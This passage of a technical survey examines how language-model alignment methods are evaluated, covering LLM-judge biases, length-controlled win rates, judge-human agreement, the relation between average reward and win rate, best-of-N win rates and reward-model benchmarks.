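Length is harder to assess because a longer response may actually be better. When Zarei and colleagues let models write summaries of any length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the two differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When they limited every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the average difference shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between length and verdict on MT-Bench. The correlation was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25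 for Zarei's unrestricted summaries. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so newer models alone can't explain the difference. The task, the prompt or the method of measurement must matter, and it would be unwise to assume that length doesn't affect current judges' verdicts.

There is less evidence on whether judges favour their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research that found this preference, and later work that linked it to the judge's familiarity with the text, which would extend the preference to text from related models. Zarei and colleagues could check one model, GPT-OSS-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries. It showed no overall preference for its own summaries compared with the other judges. Taking both responses from the same model avoids most of the problem, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*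 does with GPT-5.1. The comparisons between ARGS and its decoding baselines avoid most of it in the same way.

Small changes to the judge's prompt can matter more than any of this. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article placed after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tried, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, allowing DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer "Equal" raised the share of pairs on which its verdict depended on the order from 53% to 70%, even though the model used that option on only one of 1,200 pairs.

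Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before it chooses can help or hurt. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, picked the better MT-Bench response 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. For GPT-4o the difference was 1.4 points. Verdicts can also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges ten times at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable. Verdicts on individual items still flipped, but the overall winner was the same in all ten runs.

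Zarei and colleagues reduced the judges' dependence on order by 44% to 65% by allowing the answer "Equal" and having the judges analyse the summaries on each criterion before comparing them. But the judges then answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. More careful judging can therefore make win-tie rates more misleading, because two equal policies each have a win-tie rate of 80% if 60% of comparisons are ties.

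### Length-controlled win rates

In AlpacaEval 2, a policy can greatly raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The benchmark's baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, won 22.9% of comparisons against its normal responses when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the anchor's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that the policy wins on instruction x is

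P(win) = σ(a + b × tanh(d / s) + c × γₓ).

Here σ is again the logistic function, and a is the policy's general advantage over the anchor. The two responses differ in length by d, which has standard deviation s. Because tanh levels off for large values, the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The coefficient b measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this policy. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the anchor. In it, γₓ is the instruction's difficulty, estimated from all the models on the leaderboard, and c is the policy's sensitivity to that difficulty.

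To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average the remaining probabilities:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(a + c × γₓ).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a = −0.4, b = 0.6, and the policy's response is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, ignoring the instruction's difficulty. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46, so the policy's predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.46) = σ(0.06) = 51%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the policy is slightly favored only because its response is longer.

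The correction works better for some models than others, as these win rates from Dubois and colleagues show:

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the anchor) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

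After the correction, the effect of length nearly disappears for Mixtral, but GPT-4 still gains 12 points by giving more detail, down from 14. Some of that gain may come from better answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the response contains. Readers may well want more information, and controlling for length can remove credit for it.

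A developer could cheat by cutting short the responses on which a model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of b, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The regression also needs both short and long responses from a policy to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for both, so the corrected rate may be wrong for a policy whose responses are all long.

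Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on responses from pairs of anonymous models. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). Adjusting for length also doesn't address every way of winning without helping the user, since uninformative responses have obtained high automated win rates.

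### How often judges agree with people

Khanov and colleagues justified using GPT-4 as a judge by citing a 2023 finding that its verdicts match human ones more than 80% of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier results showing that, on the same kind of comparison, people agreed with one another about 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them.

Current judges do only slightly better on that test. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges, which included leading models from early 2026, matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched it on 83.2%, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 85.1%. The gap was far larger on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct and GPT-4o chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges have clearly improved, but no judge can match everyone's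 verdict when people disagree about which response is better.

Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the contrast with the 79% to 85% agreement to chance, but chance can't explain all of it. If three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 1/3, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, while a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement. The likely reason for the remaining difference is that kappa includes ties, which the percentages leave out. In that case, current judges agree with people about as often as people agreed with one another in 2023, with or without ties.

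*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also measured both kinds of agreement, on whether a response broke a given rule, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) measured both on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

| Study | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, chat responses without ties | 79–85% | 81% (measured in 2023) |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, rule violations | 86.7% | 88.9% |
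| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 72.0% (with the majority) | 56.0% |

The two figures in the last row aren't comparable, so they don't show that the judge outperforms people. A majority verdict varies less than one person's, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose each person independently gives the more common opinion 75% of the time. Two people then agree on 62.5% of pairs, while one person agrees with the majority of three others on 67%. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fair by testing each human rater against the pooled ratings of the rest. They used ratings of code summaries, commit messages and code readability rather than pairwise preferences. The best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on them.

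Agreement can be much lower. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that contained advertising. A majority vote of eight judges matched their choice of A, B or tie only about 48% to 50% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time if the three answers were equally common. Adding judges didn't help much because they tended to make the same errors.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans do the rating, so a paper that reports agreement needs to say who they were. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were apparently looking for different qualities than the experts were.

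### Getting more out of the judges

One way to make a win rate more accurate is to average the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most probable score. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Suppose it gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most probable score is 7 for both, which makes a tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 tests. When GPT-4o's most probable scores were tied, the averages favoured the response that people preferred 72% of the time.

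Another approach is to combine several judges and give more weight to the better ones. Xu and colleagues add a reliability γ for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model, so that

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = σ(γₖ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where s is a model's quality. In one of their experiments Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a γ of 3.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.05. If one model is better than another by 0.5, the Kimi judge prefers it 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51%, which is barely better than chance. The method estimates quality and reliability together from the verdicts, without human labels. On Chatbot Arena data it produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.9955 with the human one, against 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. In simulations, equal weighting also gave confidence intervals that became narrower around the wrong values as the data grew.

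But γ measures how well a judge follows the ranking that the judges jointly support. If they all favour long responses, a judge with a strong preference for length can look reliable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors and leave shared biases to future work. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to dilute such biases by having 66 models judge one another and giving more weight to those that ranked higher. Their ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena at 0.974, compared with 0.935 for AlpacaEval 2.

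These correlations are far higher than the agreement on single comparisons because independent errors average out over many prompts. They also come from rankings of models that differ widely in quality. ARGS and greedy decoding use the same underlying model, so their responses are likely to be closer in quality, and ties and position bias affect close comparisons most.

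## When average reward and win rate must agree, and when they need not

Average reward and win rate can rank two policies differently even if the reward model is accurate and the judge makes no mistakes, because they summarise the same preferences in different ways. The Bradley–Terry model gives the exact relationship between them.

### Average reward as average log-odds

If a response has probability p of winning a comparison, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An even chance has log-odds of 0. A 73% chance has odds of 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a policy's response y beats the anchor's response z with probability p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)). Taking the log-odds of p undoes the logistic function, which leaves

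log(p / (1 − p)) = r(x, y) − r(x, z).

Averaging both sides over the prompts, and over the responses that the policy and the anchor give, produces

mean log-odds of winning = average reward of the policy − average reward of the anchor.

The arbitrary constants c(x) cancel, as they did in the comparison of two averages. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, accordingly treat average reward as a kind of win rate, one that averages log-odds instead of probabilities and is shifted by a constant. The ordinary win rate averages the probabilities themselves:

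expected win rate = mean of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)).

The difference matters because the logistic function flattens out. Raising a response's lead over the anchor from 0 to 3 points adds 45 percentage points to its chance of winning. Raising the lead from 3 to 6 adds only 4.5, since the response was already winning 95% of the time. Both improvements contribute equally to average reward.

### How the rankings can reverse

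Suppose policies A and B are compared with the same anchor. Policy A's reward is 0.5 points higher than the anchor's on every prompt. Policy B's is 6 points higher on a fifth of the prompts and 0.5 points lower on the rest.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected win rate | 62% | 50% |
| Prompts on which it outscores the anchor | 100% | 20% |

B's expected win rate is 0.2 × σ(6) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5) = 0.2 × 0.998 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50%, which is lower than A's even though B has the higher average reward. A should also win 59% of direct comparisons with B, because it leads by 1 point on four fifths of the prompts and trails by 5.5 on the others. Uneven gains like these may be one reason ARGS had both its smallest reward lead and its highest win-tie rate against greedy decoding.

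The size of the reversal depends on how much judges disagree with one another. Reward is measured in units of that disagreement, so noisier judges would shrink all the reward differences. If every difference were a tenth as large, A would win 51.2% of comparisons and B 51.9%, the same order as their average rewards. If every difference were four times as large, A would win 88% and B 30%. If judges never disagreed, the expected win rates would be the 100% and 20% in the table's last row. Win rate therefore behaves like average reward when verdicts are close to random, but approaches the share of prompts with a higher reward as verdicts become unanimous.

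Large gains are also the hardest to estimate from preference data. A 6-point lead predicts a win 99.75% of the time and a 9-point lead 99.99%, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the data needed to learn Bradley–Terry rewards can grow exponentially with the largest reward. If a reward model mistook B's 6-point gains for 9-point gains, B's mean gain would rise from 0.8 to 1.4, but its expected win rate would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points.

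### When they have to agree

The two measures can't disagree if one policy's reward is at least as high as the other's on every prompt, because the logistic function always rises with reward. They also nearly agree when the reward differences are small, because σ(d) is within 2 percentage points of 0.5 + d/4 when d is between −1 and 1. If every response scores within 1 point of the anchor's, a policy's expected win rate is therefore roughly 50% plus 25 percentage points for each point of average reward it gains over the anchor. This condition must hold for each comparison, not just on average. Policy B's mean gain was also below 1 point, but the approximation would have given it a win rate of 70%.

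Sriraman and Block point out that expected reward and win rate also match, up to a constant factor, when the reward has only two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the higher reward wins and ties count as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference in accuracy. A policy that is right 80% of the time therefore has a 60% win rate against an anchor that is right 60% of the time.

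The best possible policy is also the same under both measures. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if Bradley–Terry holds and the policy is unrestricted, always giving the highest-reward response maximises both the average reward and the win rate against every anchor. This result is little help in evaluating real policies, because they all fall short of that optimum in different ways. A KL penalty also breaks the agreement, since only some improvements then justify moving further from the base model.

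### The case for win rate alone

Zhang and Ranganath go further and argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They consider any rule that takes a policy, an anchor, a set of prompts and people's preferences and returns a number, and they place two requirements on it.

The first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is only one prompt, the policy always gives the same response to it, and the anchor always gives another. The score must then be an increasing function, h, of the probability that people prefer the policy's response. Otherwise, a policy could get a high score for a response that people like less.

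The second is prevalence-consistency, which requires each comparison to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like policy P 30% of the time and like policy Q the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times P's score plus 0.7 times Q's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors.

The proof combines the two. Preference-consistency determines the score whenever there is one prompt and one response on each side. Every real evaluation is a mixture of such cases, and prevalence-consistency determines how to weight them. The only possible result is

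score = mean of h(probability that the policy's response beats the anchor's).

If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. But h can be any increasing function of probability, including the log-odds. When Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds equal the reward difference between a policy and its anchor, so that difference meets both conditions. Ranking A above B by ordinary win rate and ranking B above A by average reward are therefore both consistent with the theorem, which provides no basis for choosing between them.

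Their objection to average reward is narrower. People's preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, which requires more than a consistent order. If people prefer a first response to a second 60% of the time, and the second to a third 70% of the time, the model adds the log-odds (0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25) and requires them to prefer the first to the third 77.8% of the time. People might do so 72% or 90% of the time without contradicting themselves. A reward model could not then match all three figures, and its average would no longer be a function of the actual preferences. A win rate taken from the judge's verdicts doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model.

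The two conditions are also stronger than they look. Prevalence-consistency rules out the median and the average of the worst tenth of responses, because the value of either measure for a mixture of two policies is not generally the weighted average of its values for each policy. Anyone who worries about rare but serious failures has a reason to want the worst-tenth average. Prevalence-consistency also means that a mixture can never score higher than the better of its two parts, so no score of this kind can give credit for variety, which a user who asks for a birthday poem every year may value.

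An evaluation that satisfies preference-consistency can't correct the judge's preferences. The length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2 violates preference-consistency, since two responses with the same chance of winning can get different scores if their lengths differ. This violation is a flaw only if length should affect the judge's preferences. Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to evaluations that rest on preference data without further assumptions. Their theorem is convincing within that limit, but it doesn't show that a good evaluation should avoid further assumptions.

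In their experiments, the choice of h made little difference. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets to maximise probabilities, log-odds or plain logarithms, each with four strengths of KL penalty. A separate judge model was used both to label the preferences and to evaluate the results. On HH-RLHF, with a Bradley–Terry reward model, the best log-odds run won 70.5% of comparisons against the starting model, and the best run that maximised win rate directly won 69.9%. No choice of h was consistently better. How well a run had minimised its own training loss predicted its win rate much better than the choice of h did, which suggests that the difficulty of training mattered far more than the theoretical differences. The models were small, and one judge supplied all the preferences, so larger systems might behave differently.

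### What a count of wins leaves out

A win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one about equally. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) describes a choice between an action that always earns a reward of 0 and one that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of comparisons, but its mean reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Training on comparisons alone therefore favours the risky action, while maximising expected reward favours the safe one. But using rewards doesn't guarantee the safe choice. In Yu's simulations, GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of responses, chose the risky action in all 20 runs.

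The same problem arises when a policy has to trade performance on one prompt against performance on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only records of which response people preferred can always find the best available model, because such records contain no information about whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another. If a model gets slightly worse at jokes and much better at medical advice, we can't tell from a list of wins and losses whether that is a good exchange.

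Average reward takes the size of reward gaps into account, but this doesn't by itself make it the better measure. The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose one response over another, which isn't the same as how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a complete recipe to one that breaks off mid-sentence, so the gap is large even though the choice is trivial. Annotators may split evenly between two answers about a drug interaction, although one is dangerous, because few of them know enough to spot the error.

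Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Annotators choose each response about half the time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the responses nearly equal scores. More labels of the same kind wouldn't tell the two cases apart. Policy B's 6-point gains might therefore be worth far more than A's steady improvement, or far less, and we would have to look at the prompts to find out.

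### Cycles and divided users

So far every response has had a single reward that explains people's choices. Suppose instead that a prompt has three possible responses, X, Y and Z, and people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by 70% to 30%. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

Xing proves that rewards reproducing all the preferences exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the cycle above, each step has log-odds of 0.85, so the total is 2.54. In the earlier example with 60%, 70% and 77.8%, the return step from the third response to the first has a probability of 22.2%, and the total is 0.41 + 0.85 − 1.25, which is zero apart from rounding.

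A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons would assign X, Y and Z the same reward. Three policies that always gave X, Y and Z respectively would have equal average rewards, even though each would win 70% of comparisons with one of the other two and 30% with the other. Win rates would describe every pair correctly, but the policies' ranking by win rate would depend on the anchor.

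Preferences can form a cycle across a group even when each individual's are consistent. If a third of users rank three responses X > Y > Z, a third Y > Z > X, and a third Z > X > Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Xing looked for such patterns in human votes from Chatbot Arena and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce. No single scale of rewards can represent that component.

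Reward rankings can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences form no cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, and Y beats Z by 88% to 12%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards still put Y first, because Y's large win over Z raises its reward by more than its narrow loss to X lowers it. A policy that always gave Y would have a higher average reward than one that always gave X, but would lose to it 60% of the time.

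Y does rank first by average win rate against the other two responses, with 64% to X's 60%. Voting theorists call the option with the highest such average the Borda winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry reward learning without a KL penalty always chooses the Borda winner. In this example, average reward therefore agrees with the win rate against an anchor that gives all three responses equally often, but disagrees with the head-to-head result.

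Disagreement between users causes a further problem, which the earlier figures for A and B can illustrate if we apply them to people instead of prompts. Suppose 80% of users value response X 1 point more than Y, while the other 20% value Y 5.5 points more than X. Averaged over users, Y is worth 0.3 points more. But X wins 59% of comparisons when a randomly chosen user judges each one, so a reward model trained on those comparisons would score X about 0.35 points higher. In the earlier example, the reward model could score each prompt separately. Here the votes all concern one prompt and don't record which group each user belongs to, so average reward favours X, as the win rate does, even though Y has the higher average value.

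*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains why more data of the usual kind doesn't solve this. If everyone had the same values, enough Bradley–Terry comparisons would reveal them up to a constant. In practice, users have different values and each may supply only one comparison, which isn't enough to sort them into groups and learn a reward for each group. Collecting several comparisons per user, and recording who made them, would at least make such sorting possible.

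### A 94% win rate from random scores

Researchers can also compute a win rate without a judge by counting the response with the higher reward as the winner, as in the last row of the table for A and B. This win rate can be very misleading when the same reward model selected the responses, and best-of-N is the simplest example.

Draw N + 1 responses to a prompt from the base model. Give N of them to best-of-N, which keeps the one with the highest score, and let the remaining response represent the base model. If no two scores are equal, each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score. The base model wins only if its single response is that one, which has probability 1 / (N + 1). Best-of-N therefore wins with probability

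N / (N + 1).

This is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98.5% for N = 64. These rates hold whatever the scores measure. If the reward model assigned scores at random, best-of-16 would still win 94% of its comparisons under those scores, while a judge would find the two policies equally good. With the random errors from the earlier best-of-10 example, the researcher would report a win rate of 91% as well as a gain of 1.54 points. Replacing average reward with win rate therefore doesn't solve the problem of using the same reward model to choose responses and to evaluate them.

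*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that ties, counted as half a win, can lower the win rate from N / (N + 1) but never raise it, and that the drop is small if the base model is very unlikely to give any particular response. The drop can be larger for short factual questions, where the base model may often give the same answer. If it gives the highest-scoring answer 40% of the time, even an unlimited number of draws yields a win rate of only 80%, because 60% of comparisons are wins and the other 40% are ties.

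When the reward model that selects the best of N samples also acts as judge, the win rate against the base model therefore depends almost entirely on N. For best-of-16, the expected rate is 16/17, or about 94%, so a paper that reports 94% in this setup has only reproduced the expected value.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

The same way of counting can be useful during training. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) replaces a response's reward with a "calibrated reward", which is the probability that a response drawn from the base model for the same prompt has a lower reward, with ties counted as half. A response that scores higher than 80 of 100 base responses and lower than the rest has a calibrated reward of 0.8.

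Averaging this score over a policy's responses gives the policy's win rate against the base model, as measured by the reward model, so an average of calibrated rewards has a natural meaning that an average of raw rewards lacks. The base model's own average is 0.5 on every prompt, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. Any change to the raw scores that keeps their order leaves the ranks unchanged, so the arbitrary zero and scale of the raw scores no longer matter, and one extreme score can't dominate the mean. The best-of-N formula can also be derived from ranks. When there are no ties, the base model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of N such numbers is N / (N + 1) on average.

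The method needs many extra responses. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 per prompt, and their error bound implies that, 95% of the time, the estimated ranks for a prompt are all within about 0.14 of the true ones. With 1,000 responses the margin would be 0.04. They also checked whether the correction was needed by plotting raw scores against ranks for ten prompts from the Anthropic helpfulness data. On most prompts the scores were far from evenly spread, and the pattern varied between prompts, so the same gain in raw reward changed the rank much more on some prompts than on others.

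Training on ranks then gave higher win rates than several competing methods at the same KL divergence on the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and similar win rates on summarisation. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference datasets and with an accuracy of 76% to 78%, picked the winners. This is better than using the training reward model for evaluation, but the two models may well share some mistakes.

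Which average to maximise also depends on how people will use the policy. If users will receive the best of four responses, a policy benefits from producing an occasional excellent response, even if its typical response is somewhat worse. If an attacker will try many times to get a harmful response, the policy's worst response matters most. Balashankar and colleagues adapt the score by applying an exponential function to the rank, which emphasises the top ranks in the first case and the bottom ranks in the second. Their method improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best competing method.

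Ranks also have drawbacks. They are relative to one base model, so a rank of 0.9 among a weak model's responses may be worse than a rank of 0.5 among a strong model's. They discard the size of differences, so a response that is slightly worse than everything the base model writes and one that is catastrophically worse both get 0. And because a random reward produces random ranks, calibration can't correct a reward model that has learned the wrong thing.

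### Why best-of-N can be optimal for one target and not the other

The choice of measure can change whether a method is optimal in theory. In 2025, Huang and colleagues analysed best-of-N by the expected *true* reward of its responses, assuming that the reward model's scores were close to the true rewards in mean squared error. They found that best-of-N was not optimal and proposed a more complicated alternative. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block repeated the analysis with win rate as the target and found that best-of-N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, if N is well chosen.

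They also changed the measure of the reward model's accuracy to the pairwise error ε, which is essentially the share of pairs of base-model responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Doubling every score changes the squared error but doesn't change ε or which responses best-of-N picks. Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better target policy has two parts. The first grows roughly in proportion to N × ε, because drawing more responses makes it more likely that best-of-N picks one the reward model overrates. The second shrinks as N grows, because more draws make it more likely that the base model produces a response as good as the target's. A good N balances the two. They then show that no method limited to drawing responses from the base model and reading their scores can do much better in the worst case.

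Rare, extremely good responses explain why the conclusions differ. Suppose that one response in 10,000 has a true reward of 1,000, and all the others have rewards between 0 and 1. A policy that gives such a response 5% of the time, instead of a middling one, gains about 50 points of expected reward, but its win rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points because a middling response already wins half of its comparisons. The proof that best-of-N was suboptimal relied on cases like this, in which the reward model misjudges a small set of unlikely but very valuable responses. Sriraman and Block show that the loss of expected reward can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error approaches zero. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, no such responses exist, and in that case the earlier analysis also found best-of-N to be optimal.

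Both results are correct, so we have to choose which target to care about. Sriraman and Block argue for win rate on the grounds that a true numerical reward may not exist if people only ever compare responses. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot's tone or style, but less so when a response has consequences we could measure in another way, such as money lost or patients harmed, because the rare extremes may then matter most.

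The guarantee is also weak for reward models of ordinary accuracy. By the same analysis, best-of-N's true win rate is within N × ε of N / (N + 1), its win rate according to the reward model. With a pairwise error ε of 1% and N = 16, the true win rate is at least 94% − 16% = 78%. The ARGS reward model disagreed with about 25% of human choices. Some of those disagreements reflect noise in the labels, but if its pairwise error were 25%, the bound would reach 100 percentage points at N = 4 and allow any win rate.

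Choosing N too high still leads to reward hacking, so Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the highest-scoring 1/M of the N draws instead of the single highest. With M fixed at 16, for example, drawing 160 responses means choosing at random among the top ten. The errors then grow with M, not N, so extra draws do no harm, although someone still has to choose M.

These results use the base model as the anchor. For a different anchor, such as the GPT-4 responses in AlpacaEval, the part of the bound that comes from the reward model's errors grows by a factor of L, where L is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the anchor's probability to the base model's. Two language models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text, so L may be enormous. The theory therefore gives much weaker guarantees for win rates on public leaderboards than for win rates against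 a policy's own base model.

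## How far reward scores and judged preferences agree on ordinary responses

A guarantee that depends on a reward model's error rate is only useful if we know how often real reward models are wrong. Researchers usually measure this on ordinary responses, meaning ones that weren't selected or trained using the reward model under test. They check whether the reward model scores the response a person preferred higher than the other one in a pair, and whether it ranks whole policies correctly. A reward model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

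### Single pairs and whole policies

Suppose people prefer policy A's response to policy B's on 60% of prompts, and a reward model agrees with the human choice on 65% of pairs, whichever policy won. The share of prompts on which it scores A higher is then

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%.

The first term counts the wins for A that the reward model recognised, and the second counts the wins for B that it wrongly gave to A. In general, if a is the pair accuracy and w is the human win rate,

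win rate according to the reward model = 50% + (2a − 1) × (w − 50%).

The better policy stays ahead as long as a is above 50%, but its lead shrinks, so it takes more prompts to detect. In this example, the reward model would rank A first about 73% of the time with 100 prompts and about 97% with 1,000.

This only works if the errors fall equally on both policies. Suppose B writes in a style that the reward model overrates, and the model correctly scores 50% of A's wins and 87.5% of B's. Its pair accuracy is still 65% (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.875), but it scores A higher on only 35% of prompts (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.125), even though A wins on 60%. Adding prompts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

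Pair accuracy also has an upper limit because people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As in the earlier example, two people agree about that often if each picks the more popular response 75% of the time. Even a scorer that always picked the more popular response would then match one person's choice only about 75% of the time, or slightly less often if some pairs were harder than others. The ARGS reward model's 74.58% accuracy on this dataset may therefore have been close to the limit.

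### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in two ways and then checked which test predicts how useful a reward model is for training. The first part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 comparisons in which 6,120 Chatbot Arena users judged responses from 20 leading models of the time. The second part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one model, and a good reward model should score the correct ones above the incorrect ones.

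In the training experiment, the researchers used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. In each training pair, the top-ranked response was the chosen one and a response picked at random from the ranking was the rejected one. Only the reward model differed between runs. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting policies blind, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

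The ranking column in the table gives the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 original models and the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. The last column gives the trained policies' ratings on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The untrained policy scored 1178.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Ranking of 20 models | Arena score of trained policy |
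|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| Baseline that scores length only | 59.8% | 0.34 | – |

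Skywork-Gemma-27B ranks the models best despite having the lowest pair accuracy in the table, so its many errors must have largely cancelled out. The length baseline picks the winner of a pair more often but ranks the models badly, because its errors always favour the wordier model. Language-model judges can also be much better at ranking systems than at judging single comparisons. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five recent judges had a median kappa of only 0.22 with individual human votes, but the median judge ordered 30 of 36 pairs of systems as people did.

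Of the measures that Frick and colleagues computed from the human votes, pair accuracy best predicted how people rated the trained policies. Its correlation with those ratings is 0.71 across the nine reward models in the table, against −0.05 for the ranking column. This makes sense because a reward model that builds preference pairs for training has to distinguish between several responses by the same policy, and recognising that one company's model is better than another's helps little with that.

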